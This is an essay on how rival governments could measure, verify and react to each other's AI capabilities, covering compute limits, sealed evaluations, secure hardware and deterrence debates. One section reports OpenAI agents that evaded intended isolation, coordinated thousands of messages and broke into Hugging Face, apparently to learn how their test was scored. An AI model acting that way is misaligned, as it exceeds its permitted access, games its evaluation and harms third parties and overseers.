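A rival may never publish its best model, but it still has to train and run the model on physical equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to look for that equipment. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect a data centre's heat. Governments can estimate its electricity use, follow chips through customs records and look for large payments to chip makers. Economists have similarly compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth to judge whether officials were exaggerating.

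A data centre's electricity use puts a rough upper limit on how much computing it can do. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts. A chip like Nvidia's H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and cooling, so the site could run about 70,000 of them. Each might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum speed. In 100 days the site could do about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 70 times as many as DeepSeek needed for V3's final training run.

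The figure is an upper limit on how much training the rival could have done at the site in that time. It doesn't mean that the resulting model is 70 times as good as V3, and there may be no such model. The rival may use the site mostly to answer customers' questions. Its chips may do less work per watt, or sit idle because of bad software.

Better training methods can also make up for fewer chips, so two countries with identical data centres could have very different models. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, a laboratory whose methods were a year ahead could match a rival's model with about a third of the computing. Over the full range, it would need between a fifth and a little over half.

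Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large-scale violations of an agreement. This is less of a problem for an analyst judging a boast. If a government claims it can run a million copies of a powerful model at once, the analyst only needs to know whether the country has close to enough chips.

Counting the chips inside a country isn't enough, because its companies can rent computers abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department responded to this possibility by restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Orders for chips are also hard to interpret. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He added that China was probably "many years behind". But a company might order few American chips because its government had discouraged it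 from buying them or because Chinese chips were already good enough for its needs.

Analysts can use factory output in the same way for drones. If a plant can make 1,000 airframes a month, the army can't have received more than 12,000 from it in a year. An analyst who doesn't know how much of the plant is working should treat 12,000 as an upper limit rather than an estimate, to avoid the mistake American analysts made about Soviet bombers. Analysts also can't learn anything about the software by counting airframes.

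Purchase records provide better evidence of what an army wants. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET searched more than 66,000 PLA procurement records and found 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. These included contracts for autonomous vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence. However, the most secret purchases don't appear in public records, and a contract shows only that the army ordered a system, not whether it worked.

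Insiders are the main exception among these methods, because an employee may have seen the model fail. Wasil and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers with rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report. A single witness may be mistaken or have a grudge, so an analyst would want to check the story against the physical evidence.

### When inspection reveals too much

A state that wants better evidence has to ask for access, and the rival may have good reason to refuse even if its claim is true. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even if both would rather stop arming. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the naval and land arms competition between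 the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

Iraq's fears had some basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspections can also help a rival choose targets for an attack, because inspectors learn where a government keeps its secret equipment.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect. Foreign inspectors can examine a missile or a fighter's wings without taking the weapon home, but a laboratory that hands over its model's weights as proof gives the rival the model and loses its lead. Even a long list of the model's answers could help the rival train its own model through distillation.

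Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar concerns, with fairly encouraging results. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the record of agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian forces, and nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations.

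Three of his findings seem especially useful for AI:

- Governments accepted a lot of intrusion when they cared enough. Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre.
- Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss the important ones. An early system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system as a result.
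- The strong systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors began with research reactors before moving on to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones.

The finding of "no known major failures" leaves open the possibility of undetected violations, which would not appear in the record. Baker's optimism about AI also depends on preparation. He thinks the difficulties of verifying rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips would be manageable if engineers first developed secure and affordable ways of checking those chips. He estimates that the direct costs of inspection would then be similar to or lower than those that states accepted for nuclear power.

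A measurement can sometimes settle a question while revealing very little else. The treaty that banned medium-range missiles covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, without having to open a missile (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

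Fujimoto and Benz think that no physical measurement can yet reveal whether an AI system will behave dangerously. That is a serious objection to a treaty about safety, but a claim about performance is easier to check, since a model either solves a problem or doesn't. They also point out that negotiations are slow while AI changes quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate the first START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. An agreement on how to run a test would therefore stay useful longer than one on a particular score.

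### Proving a score without handing over the model

Suppose a government claims that its secret model can find serious flaws in software. It could prove this to a rival as follows.

1. The owner *commits* to a model. It runs the model's file, together with the harness and a random number that it keeps secret, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. It gives the rival the fingerprint. The rival can't work backwards to the model, and the owner can't find a different file with the same fingerprint.
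2. The two sides agree on a kind of question, and the rival writes far more than the test needs. For this claim, each question could be a program with a flaw the rival has planted. A question counts only if it comes with a solution that passes its own automatic check. Otherwise the rival could make the test impossible.
3. They choose the questions at random. Each side picks a number and sends the other a fingerprint of it. They then reveal both numbers, add them together and use the total to select the questions, so neither side can control the choice.
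4. They run the test on a machine that both trust. The machine has no outside connection, which also rules out help from human experts. It checks the fingerprint, loads the questions and marks the answers.
5. The machine releases the score and erases everything else.

If the test has 100 questions, it has only 101 possible scores, so the rival learns less than seven bits of information about the model. A score of 80 would support a true success rate of between about 71% and 87% on questions of that kind. The sides could reveal even less by releasing only whether the model passed an agreed mark.

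The owner has to commit to a model before anyone opens the questions, or it could train a special model to answer them. The rival also can't reuse a question the owner may have seen.

OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried a test of this kind with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used a protected Nvidia chip and replaced the secret model with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. The trial showed that a developer and a tester can keep secrets from each other and still get a result. It was much easier than a test between governments would be, because the two sides were on good terms and risked no secrets.

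### Secure hardware, mathematical proofs and trusted testers

The fourth step is the difficult one, because rivals rarely trust the same machine. They could use secure hardware, replace the shared machine with a mathematical proof, or give the job to a third party.

| Approach | Measured cost | Largest model in the tests described here | What both sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Less than 7% slower for most requests | 70 billion parameters, in compressed form | The chip maker and the guards |
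| Zero-knowledge proof | Thousands of times slower | 13 billion parameters | The mathematics and its software |
| Third party | Little extra computing | Leading commercial models | The tester |

Some modern chips can encrypt the data they are working on and sign a statement of which program they are running. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues measured how much this slows Nvidia's H100. The slowdown was less than 7% for most requests to a language model and almost zero for the largest model tested. That model fitted on one chip, whereas the leading models need many. Nvidia claims that its newer Blackwell chips can protect data moving between chips with almost no loss of speed.

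The main problem with secure hardware is therefore trust, not speed. The owner has to trust the chip to keep the model secret, and the rival has to trust it to report the right score. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, although Nvidia denied that there were any. American officials would be similarly reluctant to put a secret model on a Chinese chip. Both governments would probably also want their own guards in the room, because someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract its secret keys. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail did this to protected Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

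A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for a shared machine. It lets one side convince the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that the committed model produced a certain score on certain questions. The owner runs the model on its own computers and keeps the weights there. The owner has to see the questions, but by then it can no longer change the model.

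These proofs need far more computing than running the model does. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Without the proof, the same pass takes a fraction of a second. DeepSeek's V3 is much larger, with 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token.

The rival needn't ask for a proof of every answer. The owner could first commit to all its answers, and the rival could then pick some at random for the owner to prove. If the owner had altered one answer in ten, 30 checks would find at least one altered answer about 96% of the time. This works well for short answers but badly for a long cyber exercise like the ones the UK institute runs, in which a model may use 100 million tokens. Sun and colleagues' test covered 2,048 tokens, and at that rate a proof of one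 full exercise would take nearly a year and a half on a single chip, even for a model with 13 billion parameters.

A trusted tester can handle models of any size, as the UK institute's work on Mythos and Astra shows. Human testers can also notice things that a score leaves out, such as a model that cheats or attacks the wrong target. But Britain is an American ally, and Beijing would have little reason to accept its word about an American model. A neutral government might be more acceptable to both sides but lack the expertise. States solved this problem for nuclear material with an international agency whose inspectors check declared accounts. No agency has comparable powers over AI.

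Secure hardware with guards from both sides seems the most practical choice for a first test between governments. Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm results from small models or short answers, which would be useful if the two sides couldn't agree on a chip. A neutral tester would be better for long tasks, if they could find one.

### Why no test can prove that a stronger system doesn't exist

All three approaches test only the model the owner chooses to submit. A score of 80% proves that the owner has a system at least that good on such questions, but the owner may be keeping a much better one secret.

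This limit matters little to a state that wants to deter an attack, because the state only needs its rival to believe that it has at least a certain level of strength, and a sealed test can prove that. The limit matters much more when a state wants to reassure its rival. "We have stopped training larger models" and "we have no system that can attack your power grid" are both claims that something doesn't exist, and no number of low scores can prove them.

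A sealed test establishes a minimum for a rival's capabilities. Estimates of its chips and power give a rough maximum, because they indicate how much training it could have done. The gap between the two may be very large, for example when the tested model resembles V3 and the rival's data centre could train a model with 70 times as much computing. More inspections could lower the maximum by showing that the data centre was used for something else.

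Nuclear inspectors look for undeclared facilities by combining their own information with tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigating suspicious sites. Their job is easier than an AI inspector's would be, because bomb material requires special plants and an international network of 300 stations monitors for nuclear tests. Training a very large model also takes a conspicuous amount of equipment, but storing the finished model doesn't. At one byte per parameter, V3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of confirming that nobody was training a huge model than that nobody already had one.

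### What laboratories and governments have agreed

In September 2026, American laboratories promised outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI that provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

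An evaluator who works inside a laboratory could see models that the company hasn't released, which no outside tester can do. But the pledges were about safety and the pace of development, not proving capabilities to foreign governments. China would gain something from the pledges only if the evaluators published their findings and Beijing found them credible. It would want to know who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether the company can stop them from publishing. The last question matters because evaluators may sign non-disclosure agreements, as METR did with OpenAI.

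The American and Chinese governments also held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. On 25 September the White House announced that the next exchange would take place by November and the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing called them the "AI" dialogue, as the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

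It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a separate round of AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still proposing subjects for the next round in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

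Bessent came closest to mentioning checks. He said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods falls far short of letting a rival test a model, which neither government appears to have offered.

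After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human. This would be even harder to verify, because a satellite can photograph a launch but can't show whether an officer approved it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do.

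Talks can be informative even without inspections. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue a dialogue on AI safety would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to take part, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say very little. The incident channel has the same problem, because a government that reports a dangerous failure also reveals that it has a system capable of causing one.

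If Baker is right that strong inspection systems grow out of weak ones, the two governments could start by agreeing on a set of questions, running the same open-weight model on them separately and comparing scores. This would reveal almost nothing, since anyone can download the model. If the scores differed, the testers could find out why before either government had to trust a result about a model it couldn't see.

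## Anticipating how a rival will react

A rival that believes a display might back away from a confrontation, but it might also copy the system, find a way to defeat it or plan an attack on the laboratory that built it.

| Reaction | When it is most likely | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The rival was considering an attack and now expects it to fail | Often nothing |
| Imitation | The rival has the engineers and equipment to build something similar | New research programmes and similar products |
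| Countermeasures | The display revealed a weakness, or a threat the rival can block | Software updates, new jammers |
| A faster race | The rival fears falling behind but thinks it can catch up | Bigger budgets, earlier deadlines |
| Sabotage | The rival fears a permanent defeat and doubts it can catch up | Break-ins or damage that nobody claims |
| Negotiation | Both sides fear the same accident or expense | Talks and agreed definitions |
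| Indifference | The rival doesn't believe the display or wants something else from AI | Unchanged plans |

Deterrence is the hardest of these reactions to confirm, because an attack the rival called off looks the same from outside as one it never planned. The reactions can also occur together. The rival's defence ministry may buy jammers in the same month that its foreign ministry proposes talks.

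Even when analysts can see what a rival did after a display, the display may not have caused it. They can check whether the rival had started before the display, whether its actions fit what the display revealed, and who gained by blaming the display.

### Jervis on misperception

Three of the biases that Robert Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) are especially useful for predicting reactions.

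People fit new evidence to what they already expect. Jervis didn't consider this irrational in itself, since nobody could interpret a rival's behaviour without some prior theory of it. The error is to treat ambiguous evidence as confirmation. If China parades a drone on a truck, an official who expects China to overtake the United States may see it as proof that this is happening, while a colleague who expects Chinese propaganda may see it as proof of propaganda.

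People also see a rival as more unified than it is. They mistake accidents, sales campaigns and quarrels between departments for parts of a plan. CNAS (2019), in a report based on meetings with Chinese officials, officers and executives, warned that China's leadership on AI is a large group with diverse views. Chinese observers can make the same mistake about the United States when a company happens to launch a product in the same week that the president boasts about American technology.

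Governments tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. When a rival arms, such a government rules out fear as the motive and concludes that the rival is preparing for aggression. It then arms in response, and the rival reasons the same way.

Jervis also observed that governments take too much credit when a rival does what they want, and blame the rival's character when it doesn't. A state that shows off a drone swarm and then sees no attack will probably believe that the swarm deterred one. If the rival doubles its drone budget, the state will probably say that the rival would have done so anyway.

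### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. Two months later, on 20 July, China's State Council issued a plan that set goals for AI up to 2030. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) is an English translation of the plan.

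Many people have connected these events. TVO's *China's Sputnik moment*, an extract from a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, compares the match in Wuzhen to the launch of Sputnik. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that the defeats played a role in the plan. However, Lee invests in Chinese AI companies and the professors worked in a field that stood to gain from the plan, so all three had some interest in AI seeming urgent.

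The Wuzhen match came too late to have started China's AI planning. In June 2017, before the July plan appeared, *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) reported that China had already released several national plans involving AI, set up a deep learning laboratory under Baidu and begun preparing a large project called "AI 2.0". CFR's *Beijing's AI Strategy* adds that ministries, provinces and cities such as Shanghai already had AI policies under the then-current five-year plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues), Rogier Creemers calls the July plan "a legacy of central planning" rather than a moonshot.

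AlphaGo's 2016 match had more time to influence policy, and there is better evidence that it influenced the Chinese military. Kania found that the PLA held high-level seminars on it. Some Chinese military thinkers took AlphaGo's success as a sign that AI could help commanders make decisions in war. The match was weak evidence for this because Go players, unlike commanders, can see the whole board and can't break the rules.

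Xiao tested the effect of AlphaGo's release by applying the *synthetic control method* to data on more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. This method estimates what would have happened without an event by combining trends that the event shouldn't have affected. Xiao found that military publications on AI rose significantly above that estimate after the release. This is much stronger evidence than the professors' recollections, although an army can publish many papers about AI without building anything, and another event in 2016 could have contributed to the rise.

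AlphaGo therefore probably sped up Chinese military interest in AI and gave supporters of existing plans a good argument, though DeepMind had intended neither. Some observers saw Google's hosting of the Wuzhen match as an attempt to get back into the Chinese market. The Chinese authorities responded by banning live streams of the match.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

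The delay suggests that investors were reacting more to publicity than to new technical facts. DeepSeek had published its low training cost in December, and specialists had been able to test R1 for a week. In the meantime, the DeepSeek app had become one of the most downloaded in the United States.

Americans with opposite aims cited the same DeepSeek model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that it made controls on chip exports more important, while opponents said it proved the controls had failed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI has argued against some AI rules, including rules on copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt the United States in a race with China. DeepSeek made that argument more persuasive, but companies have commercial reasons to make it anyway.

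The race also had momentum before R1. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at every mental task, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The day after R1 appeared, before most politicians had heard of it, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

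Smaller reactions are easier to attribute to DeepSeek. Australia and Taiwan, among others, banned its products from government devices within weeks, citing security. They would have been unlikely to do so if the app had stayed obscure.

### The Beijing parade of September 2025

At the September 2025 parade, China showed several drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such drones was behind China's. Officials then pushed American companies to move faster. One defence official said Anduril had started building its Fury drone three months early as part of an effort to close the gap.

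On this account the parade directly sped up the race, but most of the American effort began before it. The Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop a drone of this kind in April 2024, and the company announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade. The parade can therefore explain at most why the factory was finished three months early, and a company may finish a factory early for many reasons.

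It is also uncertain what the officials based their conclusion on. Frenkel and colleagues cite three unnamed officials, who presumably had secret intelligence as well as pictures of trucks. The Pentagon was asking for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, and a Chinese lead helped justify the request. The officials may still have been right, but Frenkel and colleagues also write that it is unclear which country is furthest ahead.

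Chinese specialists have been less confident about their own progress. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022, and found that they described serious obstacles to developing and using military AI. The articles are older than the parade, and an engineer may exaggerate a problem to get money for solving it. Even so, they were written for Chinese colleagues and not to impress Washington, and an American official who judged only by the parade would have missed the problems they describe.

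### Foreign reactions to Mythos and Astra

The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra alarmed governments in 2026. Britain's first response was to measure those abilities, as its AI Security Institute was already doing with earlier models. France went further and brought the heads of AI companies before the UN Security Council in September.

Chinese officials publicly called for cooperation and criticised American dominance. At the Security Council, China rejected a "quest for digital hegemony", and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should give development and security equal weight and keep politics out of AI. Much of this repeated earlier statements. Asked about military AI for the April New York Times report by Frenkel and colleagues, an embassy spokesman, Liu Pengyu, said that China had already proposed international rules and wanted "a prudent and responsible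 attitude". China and the United States had also agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Mythos and Astra probably affected the timing and subjects of the AI talks between the United States and China more than the decision to hold them. The two governments announced their next AI talks and the incident channel three weeks after Astra went on sale, and the model may have made both more interested in talking, especially about incidents. But their delegations were already meeting about trade, and China had been interested in rules for AI for years.

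Some Chinese analysts don't think building the strongest model is the most important goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes the American effort as a quest for "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass humans. The subtitle borrows Mao Zedong's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, and Di envisions a world that depends on cheap Chinese AI. Someone with this view could accept all of Astra's test scores and still see no reason to change strategy.

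Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found a similar attitude among Chinese experts more widely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he wrote that most reports agreed these experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. He wrote this in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it is evidence of what Chinese experts expected beforehand. By Jervis's reasoning, they would tend to interpret Mythos as one more step in a long competition.

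Public statements are weak evidence of what Beijing concluded, because a government could call for cooperation whether or not it was worried. If Chinese agencies suddenly replaced old software or moved sensitive networks off the internet, that would be better evidence that they took the models' cyber abilities seriously.

### The Hugging Face break-in as an unplanned display

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into the company Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR's August investigation reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

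The attack let every foreign government learn something about OpenAI's systems, though nobody planned it as a message to China. It was also very hard to dismiss as marketing. Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, and it was one reason OpenAI paused training that August.

A rare accident can be strong evidence. Suppose a laboratory whose agents are capable of breaking into a real company has a 5% chance of this happening by accident in a given year, and a laboratory with much weaker agents has a 0.1% chance. The accident is 50 times as likely if the agents are capable, which is a likelihood ratio of 50. In the earlier example, also with invented figures, a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" dangerous abilities had a likelihood ratio of only 2.

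The break-in should therefore have persuaded rivals more than a staged demonstration of the same skill. But a government would want to prove something different. The break-in showed that the agents could get into one technology company, whose defences may have little in common with a military network's. It didn't show that OpenAI could direct them at a chosen target, or that the US government had similar agents. It also suggested that OpenAI couldn't reliably control them.

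A rival might react to that last point with fear instead of respect. It could ask for talks on preventing accidents, or start planning to disable the next system before it escapes. The incident was also good publicity for the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to defend itself.

Because the agents attacked an American company, few people would suspect that Washington had ordered it. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Chinese officials might well have thought the attack was deliberate and the claim of an accident was an excuse, especially if they assumed that OpenAI and the American government act together. A planner can't control who is harmed by an accident, but can decide in advance who will call the other government and what evidence to offer.

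### Experiments and wargames

Most experiments on AI and crises use imagined scenarios. The most directly relevant to threats is *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia would carry it out with an automated launch system. The reasoning is that a leader who hands the decision to a machine can't easily back out of the threat.

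Applying this lesson would be very dangerous for a government. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a deterrent threat also needs reassurance, because the rival has to believe it will be safe if it complies. If the rival thinks nobody can call the machine off, it has less reason to comply.

Uncrewed weapons without such a commitment may have the opposite effect. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame among powers in East Asia where AI was widespread. Crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, probably because putting people in danger shows more commitment. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems caused unintended escalation. This was a single game, so it can suggest how a crisis might go wrong but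 can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) compared groups that played similar crises with different aircraft. The players responded with more restraint when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed plane. The drones were remotely piloted, but the result probably carries over to autonomous ones, since the main difference from the crewed plane was that nobody died. If so, a state can fly an AI-controlled aircraft near a rival at less risk of war, but the rival will learn less from the flight about how much the state is willing to lose.

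A little knowledge of AI may make people trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice that sometimes came from AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to relying on it. Those with slightly more experience tended to rely on it too heavily, but this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. If officials are similar, a display may be more impressive to someone who has used a chatbot than to someone who has built one. However, the experiment tested trust in one's own system, and people may judge a rival's differently.

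None of these studies exposed Chinese officials to a real display of AI capabilities. Xiao's study of AlphaGo has the advantage of measuring how people in the PLA responded to a real event, although the response it measured was writing papers.

### The argument that a lead invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which tries to dominate through AI will provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper is about *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. If a rival builds one and loses control, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, other states have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

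Hendrycks and colleagues call the expected result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make an open bid for dominance, because it would expect the others to stop it by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. To keep this stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

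On this argument, a boastful display looks dangerous because it can convince a rival that the bid has begun. A modest and honest display might help by showing that the leading state is not as far ahead as its rival feared.

A simple model shows which beliefs matter. Patell and Guest suppose that preventive conflict would cost the rival *c*, and that being dominated would cost it *V*. If *p* is the rival's estimate of the chance that this will happen, it holds back only when *p* × *V* is no more than *c*. With *c* at 10 and *V* at 100, the rival attacks once *p* passes 10%. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.)

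They also list three things the rival may doubt: that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival puts the probabilities of these at 30%, 40% and 50%, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Then *p* is 6%, and the rival holds back. An impressive display that raises the second figure to 80% doubles *p* to 12%, which is enough for the rival to attack. If the United States also persuaded the rival to lower the third figure to 30%, *p* would fall to about 7%, and the rival would hold back again.

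The rival would also consider how likely an attack is to work. If an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the rival should wait until *p* reaches 20%. Mazarr's main objection to MAIM is that the chance of success is low. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. He adds that a state might respond to the threat by racing even faster, hoping to finish before its rival can act.

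Lonergan doubts that a state could say clearly what it was trying to deter. Nobody knows what superintelligence would look like, and there may be no reliable sign that a rival is about to build it. MAIM treats development as all-or-nothing and assumes that armies will adopt the result as soon as it exists. Even clear threats may not discourage states that think the prize is enormous. She accepts that a state might influence a rival by threatening its chips, energy supplies or data centres. But she thinks that deterring a particular use of AI is more realistic than deterring its development, because governments have had more success deterring specific cyberattacks than hacking in general.

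Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the nuclear analogy backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could still retaliate after an attack, so striking first was pointless. MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind, and make their infrastructure and societies harder to disrupt.

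His alternative depends on progress being gradual and uneven. He expects superintelligence to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps", with some fields lagging far behind others, so that no single moment would frighten a rival into war. He admits that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that a sudden threshold could change everything. Displays could undermine his case, because a developer that saves up several months of progress for one dramatic launch makes gradual progress look like a jump.

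In reply to critics, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that superintelligence would create these tensions whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that the doctrine would create the danger, but not to the objection that announcing readiness to attack could make a tense situation worse.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group of RAND researchers at the low end. Sabotage short of war is easier to imagine. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first. People who work in security may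 be unusually worried about attacks, but they are also the most likely to have seen attempts.

A display can also change whether a rival thinks racing is worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

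They reply that racing adds large risks, including loss of control and war. Suppose these risks lower a country's payoff by 1.5 whenever it races. Racing alone then yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, but a country whose rival races still gets more from racing (0.5) than from restraint (0). Each country should now race only if it expects the other to. A display that looks like the start of a race could therefore cause one, even if the country only wanted to attract investors.

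### Whether reassurance would be believed

Patell and Guest propose a strategy of *restraint*, in which the United States would try to convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They sketch several measures that could work together. The last column of the table includes some of their own doubts.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Why the rival might doubt it |
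|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Breaking a promise would damage America's reputation | A dominant country may no longer need a good reputation |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that models follow | The models would refuse to help with an attack | Someone could retrain them, or keep another model secret |
| More congressional control over secret weapons and first strikes | More people could object to an attack | The rules have gaps, and Congress might agree to the attack |
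| Keeping many American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | Victory might be worth far more than the chips |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The United States couldn't use them to strike first | It would have other weapons, and might fool the sensors |
| Automatic shutdown of key American systems after a first strike | An attack would punish the attacker | A false alarm could trigger it, so Washington might refuse |

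The first three could begin fairly soon. The others need new technology or a willingness to give up sovereignty, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to show that willingness today.

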